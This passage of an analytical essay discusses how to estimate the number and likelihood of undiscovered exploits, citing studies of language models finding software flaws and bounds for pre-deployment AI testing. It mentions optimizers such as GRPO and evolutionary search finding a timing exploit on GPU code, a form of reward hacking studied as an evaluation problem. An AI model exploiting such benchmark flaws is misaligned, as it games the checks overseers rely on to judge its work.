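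The independence assumption can be far off for language models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on finding 95 known security flaws in real software, with four attempts per model. Individual models found between 38 and 65 of the flaws when they had a generated summary of the code. If their successes had been independent, the expected number of flaws found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten about 0.03. The actual numbers were 21 and 11.

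The models may miss the same flaws because they were trained similarly, but some flaws are also harder to spot, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in programs written in C. Dependence of this second kind comes from the code, as the environment view would predict, but it biases capture-recapture just as much as similar training does. Changing models helped only slightly more than repeating one: one attempt from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, while four attempts by the best model found 65. The researchers work for AISLE, the company whose language-model system found all 95 flaws, so the list leaves out any that such a system tends to miss.

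Developers may care more about the chance that the next run will reveal a new exploit than about how many exploits exist. A common estimate of that chance, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of exploits seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 40 runs each end in one exploit or none, and two exploits appear only once, the estimate is 5%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high on average, which makes it cautious. The estimate from a particular test can still be too low, as it was 47% of the time in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations.

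*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter bound that stays valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. But any such bound depends on how the tester samples. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same formula means different things depending on whether a machine generates the tests or people use the software. Similarly, a low chance of new exploits under ES doesn't imply a low chance under PPO, because PPO may often produce behaviour that ES almost never does.

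### When shared causes do not matter

Some claims hold even if the optimizers aren't independent, because they concern only systems with the shared causes. For example, an engineer who has already chosen a language model may want to know whether switching from GRPO to evolutionary search would avoid the timing exploit on GPU code. If both methods find the exploit, switching doesn't help, whether the cause is the benchmark, the model or a paper in the model's training data. Similarly, a claim about today's language models in general can treat common training text as part of what these systems are.

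The reply is sound, but it changes how to count the evidence. If the claim covers only today's language models, then runs that start from the same model are repeated measurements of that model, even if they use different search methods. The experiments on the transaction task include 238 checked runs and three search systems, but only two language models. The narrower claim also gives no reason to expect the same exploit from a robot's network that starts with random weights, or from any optimizer that hasn't been trained on a description of the flaw.
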